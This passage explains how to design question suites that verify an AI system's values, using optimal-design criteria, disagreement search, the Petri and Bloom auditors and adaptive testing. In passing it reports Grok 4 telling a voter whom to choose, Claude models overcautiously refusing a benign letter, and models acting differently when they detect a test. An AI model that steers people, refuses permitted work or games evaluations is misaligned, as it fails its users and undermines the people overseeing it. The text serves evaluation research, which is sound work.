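| Feature difference x | p | Information x²p(1 − p) |
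|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The best question here is one that the system answers the same way 92% of the time. With two or more features, a dilemma can have large feature differences and still keep p at 50%. For example, if both weights are 1 and x = (3, −3), each option is much better in one respect, and these advantages cancel out. The system's answer helps to show which weight is larger but gives no information about their sum.

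### Scoring a whole suite

To compare suites, the tester has to reduce M to a single number. There are several ways to do this, known by letters:

- *D-optimality* maximises the determinant of M, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- *A-optimality* minimises the sum of the diagonal of M⁻¹, which is the total variance of the estimated weights.
- *G-optimality* minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z, the variance of the predicted reward difference, over all comparisons z that the tester cares about.

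Suppose a tester can ask only two of three questions, with feature differences (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and p is 0.5 for all of them. With the first and third questions, M has diagonal entries of 0.25 and 0.25 and off-diagonal entries of zero, so its determinant is 0.0625. With the first and second, M has diagonal entries of 0.5 and 0.0025 and off-diagonal entries of 0.025, so its determinant is 0.5 × 0.0025 − 0.025² = 0.000625, which is 100 times smaller.

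| Questions | Determinant (D) | Total variance (A) | Largest variance over the three comparisons (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.0625 | 8 | 4.04 |
| Second and third | 0.0625 | 8.04 | 4.04 |
| First and second | 0.000625 | 804 | 800 |

The first two questions are near-duplicates, and together they provide almost no information about the second weight. If the tester asks each of them 100 times, the standard error of that weight is about 2.8, compared with 0.2 if the tester asks the first and third questions instead.

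D-optimality also gives a quick way to pick the next question. According to Stanford's slides, adding a question raises the log of the determinant by ln(1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx), where Σ is the current covariance of the weights. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1 and the tester has asked the first question 100 times. The second question would then raise the log of the determinant by 0.012, and the third would raise it by 0.22.

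Finding the exact best subset of a large pool is usually too hard. The standard shortcut gives each question a fractional share of the suite. M is linear in those shares, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. The tester then rounds the shares to whole questions. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how to do this when each comparison can appear only once and at most one comparison can come from each group of related texts. After rounding, they swap questions in and out as long as the score improves.

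### Designing to tell values apart

The criteria above aim to estimate weights precisely. In 1975 the statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed *T-optimality*, which aims to tell one model from another. The tester fixes one model f and considers a rival g with free parameters v. If question i has share sᵢ of the suite, the score is

T = min over v of Σ sᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ, v))²

The minimum is the gap between f and the rival's closest fit to f. The tester chooses the shares that make this gap as large as possible.

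Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, consider the case where f is the curve 1 + x + x³ for x between −1 and 1 and the rival is any straight line. The closest line, 1 + 1.75x, differs from f by 0.25 at −1, −½, ½ and 1, and by less everywhere else, so a T-optimal experiment takes measurements only at those points. One T-optimal design uses just three of them, which is enough to show that no straight line fits but not to estimate the four coefficients of a cubic. Dette and Titoff find that T-optimal designs often can't estimate every parameter of the larger model.

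For yes/no answers, the *Kullback-Leibler distance* replaces the squared difference. It is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p and q are the probabilities of a yes under the fixed model and the rival. If the fixed model is right, this is the average evidence each answer gives against the rival, measured as the log of how many times likelier the answer is under the fixed model than under the rival.

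Suppose the intended weights are (1, 1) and the rival ignores the second feature, so its weights are (v, 0). Whatever v is, the rival answers all three questions in this table at random. The last column gives the approximate number of questions needed before an aligned system's answers are typically 100 times as likely under the intended weights as under the rival's.

| x | Aligned system answers correctly | Information about the second weight | Evidence per answer | Questions needed |
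|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 73% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 42 |
| (0, 3) | 95% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 9 |
| (0, 5) | 99.3% | 0.17 | 0.65 | 7 |

The last question is the worst of the three for estimating the weight but the best for verification. A verification test should use questions that are easy for an aligned system and hard for its rivals, as Q5 was for the office assistant. Taking the minimum over v also matters. The question (1, 1) can help distinguish an aligned system from a rival with weights (1, 0), but a rival with weights (2, 0) answers it exactly as an aligned system would.

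T-optimality suits verification because it treats the two models differently, assuming that the fixed model is true. Harman and Müller (2017) stress this asymmetry in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*. It suits a value tester, who has one special candidate, the intended values, though it is a drawback for a scientist with two equally plausible theories. With several rivals, such as B, C and D, the tester can maximise the smallest T. For identification, Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2014), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, describe a version that sums T over all pairs of models. They report that the original algorithm fails with more than five comparisons between models, while theirs handles over 240, so a long list of candidates need not be an obstacle.

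D- or A-optimality is better if the developer wants to know how far off each weight is, perhaps to correct it in training. But Harman and Müller note that for linear models that differ by a single term, T-optimality gives the design that estimates that term most precisely.

### Guessing the weights in advance

Fisher information depends on p, which depends on the weights the test is supposed to measure. In the example with three questions, p could be 0.5 for every question only if both weights were zero. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is the best one for a particular guess at the weights. The idea goes back to Chernoff in 1953, according to *Optimal designs for multi-response generalized linear models with applications in thermal spraying* (2013).

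A bad guess at the weights can greatly increase the number of questions needed. With one weight, the best question has w·x = 2.4, so a tester who guesses w = 1 will set x = 2.4. If the weight is really 3, the system almost always gives the same answer, and the tester needs 11 times as many questions as with the best x. If the weight is really ⅓, the tester needs about three times as many as with the best x.

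There are several remedies:

- *Bayesian designs* average the score over a range of plausible weights. In the example, a tester who splits the suite equally between x = 0.8, 2.4 and 7.2 gets at least 36% of the best possible information whether the weight is ⅓, 1 or 3. With x = 2.4 alone, that figure drops to 9% in the worst case.
- *Maximin designs* make the worst case as good as possible, so the tester needs only a range of weights and not their probabilities.
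- *Two-stage designs* use a pilot test to estimate the weights and then choose the remaining questions. For a reusable suite, a tester could run the pilot on earlier models and fix the questions afterwards, but a new model may have quite different weights.

Zhao and Jun collect preference labels in stages. They choose a warm-up set from the feature differences alone, then work in rounds, each time dropping the comparisons whose answers are already clear. At the end, they ask all the questions from those rounds again, because their confidence bound doesn't hold when earlier answers influenced the choice of later questions.

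In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues review such remedies and conclude that they offer only partial solutions for special cases. T-optimality has the same problem because it depends on the parameters of the fixed model, and Dette and colleagues warn that it can be very sensitive to them. A value tester may be better placed than most experimenters to specify these parameters, because the fixed model describes the intended values. But the tester still has to guess how consistently an aligned system acts on those values, which determines the size of the weights and therefore p.

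### Experiments with training labels

Recent studies use these methods to choose which comparisons to label when training a reward model. A neural reward model is usually too complicated for the formulas above, but its last layer is a weighted sum, so Shen and colleagues treat the inputs to that layer as the features. They estimate p with the current reward model, pick a batch of comparisons with a large determinant, collect the labels, retrain the whole network and repeat.

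Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models stood in for human labellers. Each round offered about 20,000 possible comparisons, from which the rules selected batches of 125 to 1,000. They report that D-optimality, and a variant that also counts the information from earlier rounds, gave the most accurate rankings of answers and the most stable results. Both did better than a rule based only on feature differences and a rule that chose only comparisons with predicted outcomes near 50/50, so both parts of the formula seem to matter. Smaller batches worked better, since the model could update its estimates more often.

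D-optimality also did well in Du and colleagues' experiments, where language models replaced most of the human labellers. The experiments used 17 judge models and 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. "Regret" in the table measures how far a policy trained on the learned reward would differ from one trained on a reward fitted to human choices.

| How the comparisons were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
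|---|---|---|
| No further labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Closest to 50/50 | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing the comparisons closest to 50/50 made the reward model worse than it was without further labels. The choice of measure also matters, because regret varies almost sevenfold across the table while accuracy varies by barely one percentage point.

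D- and G-optimality are among the criteria that Zhao and Jun criticise for spending labels on comparisons whose answers are already clear. In their example, each of d questions measures a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. G-optimality spreads the questions evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to get every sign right, while Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rule picks the comparison with the highest value of

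half the width of the confidence interval − the size of the estimated reward difference

This rule beat five alternatives on Anthropic's data. There, D-optimality did well early and then stalled, while picking the comparisons nearest 50/50 started slowly and caught up later.

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. The bound depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true weights from the most similar weights that would change at least one answer. This criterion is essentially T-optimality with the Kullback-Leibler distance, although they aim to train a reward model rather than test one.

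The evidence is weaker for ED-PBRL, a method for learning a user's taste in images. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026), four policies write image prompts a phrase at a time, and at each step the user picks the best of the four resulting images. The method optimises how often each policy uses each phrase, which avoids searching through every possible prompt. The user's probability of picking each image is unknown, so the method assumes that all four are equally likely. It uses a variant of A-optimality that gives more weight to errors that would affect predicted preferences.

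GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user for ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices, the reward learned with ED-PBRL's prompts predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for random prompts and 25% for guessing. Results ranged from 81.1% against 52.8% for random prompts on "cyberpunk" to 45.0% against 67.8% on "forest", and ED-PBRL did worse than random prompts on three styles. Its average advantage of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5 across the ten styles, so it could be due to chance.

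### From training labels to test questions

These studies are all about choosing which examples to label for training a reward model, whereas a value tester wants to evaluate the system that answers the questions. The formula for Fisher information is the same for both purposes, and so is the reason to avoid near-duplicates.

Du and colleagues' method for handling biased judges also carries over. A system under test may have habits that have nothing to do with its values, such as favouring whichever option comes first. If the matrix A holds the information about the values, D the information about the habits and C the overlap between them, the useful information is

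A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ

Suppose a tester asks n questions about privacy, each with a feature difference of 1 and p near 0.5, and always puts the right answer first. Then A, C and D all equal n/4, and the useful information is zero because the tester can't tell a system that always picks the first option from one that values privacy. If the tester only reorders the options so that the right answer comes first in half of the questions, C becomes zero and the useful information rises to n/4.

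Preferring questions with uncertain answers makes sense when measuring a system's weights, but not when verifying its alignment. If p is near 50% under the intended values, neither answer is clearly right, and an aligned system will give each about half the time.

Shen and colleagues also use much larger samples, labeling at least 125 comparisons a round, whereas a small test suite might have ten questions. That is too few for M⁻¹ to estimate the variances reliably. If a system gets every question right, the usual estimate of the weights is infinite, because doubling the intended weights always fits its answers better. The tester can avoid this by starting with a prior distribution over the weights, or by counting right answers instead.

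Fisher information may be unnecessary for reward models. A language model choosing between two options outputs only its choice, but a reward model scores each option. The difference between the scores is w·x with no noise, so the tester can solve for w, the last layer's weights, as with the reward reports in the polytope method.

### When the features leave something out

All these criteria depend on the tester's list of features. Suppose the list for the office assistant contains accuracy, approval and speed but not harm to third parties. The tester considers a question in which two customer files are ready, one with home addresses and one without, and the owner doesn't mind which one the assistant sends. The options have identical listed features, so x = 0 and the Fisher information is zero. The tester would therefore reject the question under every criterion, even though A and D would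 treat it differently.

The omission also distorts other answers. In Q4, A goes against the owner's preference and sends only the towns. Without a feature for harm, the options differ only in approval, so the tester would conclude that A dislikes approval.

As with an incomplete list of candidates, a minimal suite can miss such mistakes, because any answers to two independent questions will fit some pair of weights. The tester could use T-optimality to choose extra questions that distinguish the current list of features from a longer one.

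Learned features have the same problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative features, and ask whether the features that best capture human values differ from those that are best for generating text. Du and colleagues tested how errors in learned features affect their method, which has to learn how judges' biases vary between comparisons. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, a simpler design that ignored these biases did better when there was little earlier data to learn from. The two were about equal with 960 earlier examples, and Du and colleagues' method was better with 1,920.

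When the system under test is a reward model, a tester can look for blind spots by searching for pairs of answers that people judge very differently but that have the same or nearly the same last-layer features. If the features match exactly, the model must give both answers the same score, and adjusting the last layer's weights won't change that.

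## Writing questions on which candidates disagree

Experimental design can only choose among questions already written. In the office example, the tester had to write Q6 to separate A from E. Checking the six pairs of concerns showed that this question was missing, but nobody can inspect two versions of a language model in the same way. The tester has to search for questions that the two versions answer differently, or have another model generate them.

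### Looking for disagreement or for failure

Red-teamers look for any prompt that makes a system misbehave, but such a prompt may not distinguish between candidates. For example, a tester who wants to tell B from C could search for failures and stop at Q5, which both get wrong. A search for disagreement would return Q2 or Q4.

If one of the two candidates has the intended values, the other fails every question on which they disagree. But developers seldom have a system that they know to be aligned, so they usually compare systems whose values are all in doubt. Disagreement is still useful in that case, because if a question has only one right answer, two systems that answer it differently can't both be right. Nobody has to grade answers during the search, and people only have to judge the questions it finds.

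### Query by committee and maximum differentiation

In 1992, Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*, a way to choose training examples. The learner keeps several models that all fit the data so far, and requests a new example's label only if the models disagree about it. Yoav Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that, under certain conditions, the learner's error falls exponentially with the number of labels.

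Writing questions on which candidates disagree is closely related to generalised binary search. If p is the total probability of the candidates that would answer a question correctly, two candidates drawn at random disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the question's score in generalised binary search. A tester with too many candidates to list can therefore draw a few at random and look for questions on which they disagree.

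*Maximum differentiation competition*, which Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced in 2008, creates test questions by altering a picture. It compares two formulas that rate image quality. Starting from one picture, the researcher makes two versions, one that the first formula rates as high as possible and one that it rates as low as possible, while keeping the second formula's rating fixed. Swapping the formulas gives two more pictures. If people see no difference in quality between the first two versions, the first formula is wrong, but if one looks clearly better, the second formula has failed to detect the difference.

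Reward models also output a single number, so the same procedure would work on them. A tester could rewrite an answer until one reward model's score rises sharply and the other's stays the same, then ask a person whether the answer has improved.

### Controversial images

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, wanted to know which neural networks recognise images most as people do. Ordinary test images couldn't settle it, because nearly all the networks label them correctly. The researchers therefore generated images that one network would read as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. An image's score is

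c = min{p₁(7), 1 − p₁(3), p₂(3), 1 − p₂(7)}

Here p₁(7) is the probability network 1 assigns to the image containing a 7. The formula has four terms because these networks can detect several digits in one image, or none. It takes the minimum of the terms, so an image scores well only if both networks are confident. Suppose network 1 gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.2 to a 3, while network 2 gives 0.85 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7. The score is then 0.8. The researchers started from random noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and required a score of at least 0.75.

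The first experiment compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, which included 20 images for each pair of networks on which the two disagreed. The network that best predicted these ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, whereas most of its rivals had only learned to tell the digits apart. Those rivals better predicted the ratings of ordinary images, so a tester who used only ordinary images would have picked a different network.

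A second experiment used seven networks, small photographs and 60 people. The best-performing network combined both ways of learning. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

The search often produced images in which people saw nothing, especially when it compared two networks that had only learned to tell classes apart. Such an image is evidence against both networks, but it doesn't show which is better. Golan and colleagues would have preferred to choose images by information gain, but they considered it too difficult to calculate for networks like these.

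For a value question with two options, the score simplifies to

min{P(aligned system answers correctly), P(rival answers wrongly)}

If those probabilities are 95% and 90%, the question scores 0.90. If they are 60% and 99%, it scores only 0.60, which is reasonable because an aligned system would fail it 40% of the time.

### Saving human judgements of language models

Language models answer in free text, so a tester needs some other measure of disagreement. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, compare the meaning of the answers. For models i and j, they pick the instruction x with the lowest value of

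M(answer of i, answer of j) + λM(x, instructions already chosen)

M measures the similarity of two texts using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The first term favours instructions that the two models answer differently. The second term penalises repetition, and λ sets its weight. When the researchers left out the second term, four of the ten writing tasks they obtained were about poetry.

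They compared eight models on four kinds of task, with a pool of 30,000 instructions for each kind. For each kind of task, people compared each of the 28 pairs of models on ten instructions, making 280 judgements. The overall ranking matched Chatbot Arena's except in the order of the last three models.

For mathematics, the ranking of seven models could be checked against their accuracy on a standard benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.96 for the paper's method, 0.79 for randomly chosen instructions, and 0.82 and 0.68 for two rules based on the models' word probabilities. This is encouraging, but with only seven models, a few swaps in the order account for the whole difference between methods.

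The method reduces only the number of human judgements needed. For each kind of task, all eight models must first answer all 30,000 instructions, which makes 240,000 answers.

Different text also doesn't imply different values. Two models can write quite different stories that are equally good, or fail the same instruction in different ways, and the judges then declare a tie. The judges also tended to prefer long answers on writing tasks. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first, averaged 455 words, and ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221. A value tester should therefore measure disagreement by what the systems choose to do rather than how they word it.

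### AdAEM

*AdAEM* measures disagreement in values directly and writes its own questions. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025) first released the work, and the final version, by Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method looks for the question x that maximises

JSD(p₁, …, p_K) + (β/K) Σ JS(p̂, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ describes the values that model i expresses when it answers x, and p̂ describes those in the question. The first part is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how much information one expressed value gives about which model wrote the answer. It is high when each model reliably favours a different value, and zero when they all express the same mix.

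The second part deals with leading questions. A question that praises tradition may draw praise for tradition from any model, so the formula gives higher scores to questions that models answer with values of their own. However, a question that every model argues against also scores well on this part, even if they all argue the same way. A tester who wants to separate models should check that the first part is high by itself.

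The search runs as follows:

1. Start with 1,535 general topics from existing datasets, such as overwork or renewable energy.
2. Pick the topic with the highest average score so far plus a bonus for topics that the search has seldom tried.
3. Have language models write three new questions on that topic.
4. Collect answers from four cheaper models and keep those that express values the other models don't.
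5. Rewrite the question so that it fits those answers but would be less likely to draw the same opinions or values from the other models. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the score stops improving.
6. Score the result with nine models, including the original four, update the topic's average and return to step 2.

After 1,500 rounds, the researchers had 12,310 questions. A classifier marks which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values appear in the reasons a model gives. The model's final score on each value is its win rate against other models.

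Duan and colleagues compared the AdAEM questions with three older question sets, using four models. Schwartz's questionnaire gave the models nearly identical profiles. ValueBench separated the ten values from one another but hardly separated the models, and ValueDCG's results collapsed. The AdAEM questions showed much larger differences between the models. But at least three of the four models had also scored questions during the search, so the method had selected questions on which those models differed. The comparison would be more convincing with models that took no part in the search.

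A wide spread could also be noise, but other checks make that less likely. When the researchers instructed o3-mini to favour a particular value, its score on that value rose by 31% and its scores on opposing values fell by 58%. Results from five random parts of the question set were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency. Social scientists rated the questions 31.6% better at revealing differences in values than general questions written by people, and 6.7% more reasonable.

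The o3-mini experiment suggests a way to build candidates without training new models. A tester could instruct one copy of a model to follow A's ranking and another to follow B's, then search for questions they answer differently. A model instructed to follow a ranking may not behave like one that has those values, so the tester should confirm the best questions on models trained to have them.

AdAEM produces a large pool of questions that have no right answers, so a tester who wants to verify alignment still has to decide how an aligned system would answer each one, then select a small suite. Longer searches also concentrate on fewer topics as they find the most divisive ones. *Raising the Bar* (2024) describes another method, GETA, that combines question writing with an adaptive exam.

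### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang and colleagues elicit disagreement with conflicts between values instead of social controversies. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that force a trade-off between the two values in a pair. Each request has two variants in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values, because neutral requests often let a model avoid the conflict. After removing failed attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

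Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Asking a model to grade answers directly gave inconsistent numbers, so the researchers used two steps. For each scenario and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, which strongly opposes the value, to 6, which strongly favours it. A model then matched each real answer to the closest point on the scale. If rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v, the disagreement in scenario x is

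D(x) = the larger, over the two values v, of the standard deviation of r₁ᵛ, r₂ᵛ, …

Five models that score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 on one value have a standard deviation of 2.1. The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so high disagreement means that at least two models scored 3 or more points apart.

This measure can overlook a single unusual model. If eleven models score 0 and the twelfth scores 5, the standard deviation is only 1.38. A value tester would especially want that scenario, because the twelfth model may be the only misaligned one, or the only aligned one. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched separately for outliers, meaning answers that differ by at least 4 points from those of nine or more other models. Some outliers were clear faults, such as Grok 4 telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala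 Harris. Others were overcautious, such as Claude models refusing to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father.

In 5.1% of the scenarios on which the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, judges found every model's answer either noncompliant or ambiguous under OpenAI's published rules, compared with 1.1% of random scenarios. The increase is surprising, because five different answers should make it more likely that at least one complies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules are often at fault. In one scenario, giving the user information would break a safety rule, but refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. No answer complies with both, so a developer has to fix the rules before anyone can use that scenario as a test question.

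The size of the effect depends on how the judges' votes are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, a majority of judges faulted all five models 9.7% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to fault an answer, the figure is 49.4%.

The three judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 5,000 answers, Claude faulted 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, but judges who faulted answers at random at those rates would agree about 52% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

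κ = (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.42 is moderate. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For example, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude faulted it for leaving out established science.

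### Automated auditors

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates whole conversations. A researcher describes what to investigate, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and Petri scores the target model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for the target to recognise. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. This version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says an add-on called Dish can run the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use.

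Petri explores a wide range of behaviours, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one in depth. Bloom starts from a researcher's description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and reports how often it occurs and how severe it is. The released results cover four behaviours in 16 models. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

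The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's software. Its scenarios change with the initial configuration, or *seed*, so two developers who each report a Bloom score for flattery may have used quite different questions. Meridian Labs therefore asks users to cite the full seed with any result.

Both tools look for bad behaviour in one system, but a tester can adapt them to look for disagreement between two. The tester could run the same seed on an ordinary model and a deliberately misaligned one, and keep the scenarios on which their scores differ most. With Petri, the two conversations soon diverge because the auditor reacts to what the target does. To avoid this, the tester can save one conversation up to the decisive choice and give it to both systems. According to Meridian Labs, recent versions of Petri can replay recorded steps and raise an error if the replay departs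 from them. The saved conversation will contain turns that one of the systems didn't write, which may affect its choice.

### Checking what a disagreement means

Random variation is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose two systems have no preference on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and answer each at random. If the tester asks each system once, they will disagree on about 500 questions, none of them useful. If the tester asks five times and keeps only the questions on which each system always gives the same answer and the two systems' answers differ, about two will survive. Asking those questions again should remove them as well.

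To detect differences of style, the tester can replace an essay question with a choice between two actions, reword it, and swap the order of the options. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably about presentation.

Identifying ambiguity needs human judgement, so several people who know the intended values should answer each question independently, before they see the systems' answers. If they disagree, the tester should rewrite the question, clarify the specification or drop the question. In 17.9% of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the judges found that all five models complied with the rules. In one, a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The answers differed in quality, but they all complied with the rules as written.

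To check for judge error, people can mark a sample of the answers by hand, as Gupta and colleagues did. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, a September 2026 study of ten models, instead compared GPT-4o's scores with the models' own ratings on a values questionnaire and found an average correlation of 0.87. This supports comparisons between models but doesn't justify a fixed pass mark, because a judge that always scored one point too high would have the same correlation.

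### Unrealistic questions and shared flaws

A search that rewards only disagreement can drift towards situations that never arise, like the images in which people saw no digit. An aligned system might fail such a question without ever doing harm, and a model can behave differently if it detects that an artificial scenario is a test. Testers can start from real requests, have people rate how plausible each question is, and use *k-centre selection*, as Zhang and colleagues did, to keep the scenarios varied. But rarity alone is a poor reason to reject a question. Moving the coin in CoinRun produced levels unlike any the agent had seen in training, and those levels exposed its real goal.

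The best check on the questions is whether their answers predict behaviour elsewhere. Tim, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ranked each model's values using the 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios from Zhang and colleagues. The rankings predicted which value would prevail in unseen scenarios with 62% accuracy for o4-mini and 88% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tim then used Petri to test 20 pairs of values in longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. Within each model, the rankings predicted the result better than chance. They predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models, even though Tim had chosen values on which the rankings showed strong preferences. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values also did not reduce refusals overall. A clear preference in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of behaviour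 in another, especially where training has given the model a firm rule.

Searching for disagreement cannot find a flaw that every candidate shares. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although OpenAI's rules required them to present any point of view on request. Because the models agreed, their disagreement score was low. The simplest remedy is a more varied committee that includes models from other developers, models trained to have different values, and people. One model that wrote the vaccine essay would have been enough to alert the tester to the conflict.

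The tester should also run a separate search for failures and check a random sample of the questions on which the systems agree. That sample may need to be large. The judges faulted all five OpenAI models in only 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement, so a tester would have to check about 430 of those scenarios for a 95% chance of finding one such failure.

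## Adaptive and shortened tests for language models

A search for disagreement like AdAEM's can produce thousands of questions, far more than anyone wants to ask every new model. Exam boards have the same problem with their question banks, and many standardised tests solve it with *item response theory*, which puts questions and test-takers on one scale so that each student gets only the questions that suit their level. Researchers now test language models this way too, but mostly to measure capabilities, and it is less clear that the method can measure values.

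### Questions and test-takers on one scale

In the two-parameter version, a test-taker at position θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty* b is the position at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Testers usually put the average test-taker at 0 and most others between −3 and 3. If a = 2 and b = 0, models at −1, 0, and 1 succeed 12%, 50%, and 88% of the time, respectively.

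The Fisher information that an answer gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when the difficulty matches the test-taker's position:

| Test-taker's lead over the question, θ − b | P if a = 1 | Information | P if a = 2 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

With a = 2, one well-matched question gives as much information as 14 questions that are two points too easy. In the earlier example with a single weight, the best question was one that the system answered the same way 92% of the time, because a larger feature difference also made the answer more sensitive to the weight. Here the tester can change b without changing a, so the best question is one that the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

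Before an adaptive test, the tester does *calibration*, which means estimating each question's a and b from many earlier models' answers to every question. The test then runs the same kind of loop as before, with Fisher information as the score. It starts with an estimate of 0 for the new model and ends when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the bank has several questions at every half-point of difficulty, all with a = 2, and the tester's starting belief is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One test might begin like this:

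| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.5 | right | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The questions get harder until the model fails one, then stay near the limit of what it can answer. Each question adds at most 1 to the total information, so reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take at least seven more questions.

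### ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe ATLAS, which runs tests of this kind on five benchmarks. They calibrated the questions with results from a pool of over 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. ATLAS adds a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly and picks at random from the five most informative questions to avoid relying too much on one type.

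On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions, ATLAS used an average of 41 questions per model. Its estimates of θ differed from those based on the whole question bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random questions.

ATLAS was supposed to stop there at a standard error of 0.1, which would imply an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average error was twice that. Li and colleagues used different estimators for the short test and the whole bank, which may explain part of the gap, but testers shouldn't treat the reported standard error as a guarantee. Relaxing the target to 0.2 shortened the test by 11 questions and raised the average error only to 0.163.

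Fluid Benchmarking, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, also picks questions by Fisher information. According to Li and colleagues, it is calibrated on 102 models, asks a fixed number of questions, and is meant for tracking a model during pretraining. Both ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking measure capability, so their results don't show that adaptive tests work for values.

Safety benchmarks come closer to measuring values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on three of their eight benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight. Adaptive testing helps most when a few questions distinguish between models much better than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on safety benchmarks where questions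 varied widely in this respect, and by less where they were more uniform.

### Shortening an existing benchmark

A tester who wants every model to answer the same questions can choose a fixed subset instead. One common method uses past results:

1. Make a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly.
2. Group the questions that the same models tended to pass and fail.
3. Keep one question from each group as an *anchor*.
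4. Weight each anchor by the size of its group.

Suppose 1,000 questions are divided into groups of 500, 300 and 200, each represented by one anchor question. If a new model passes only the anchors for the first two groups, its estimated score is 80%. Other methods train a statistical model to predict the full score from the answers to the chosen questions. A third approach gives the new model a short initial test, finds earlier models with similar answers, and builds a subset of questions suited to the new model.

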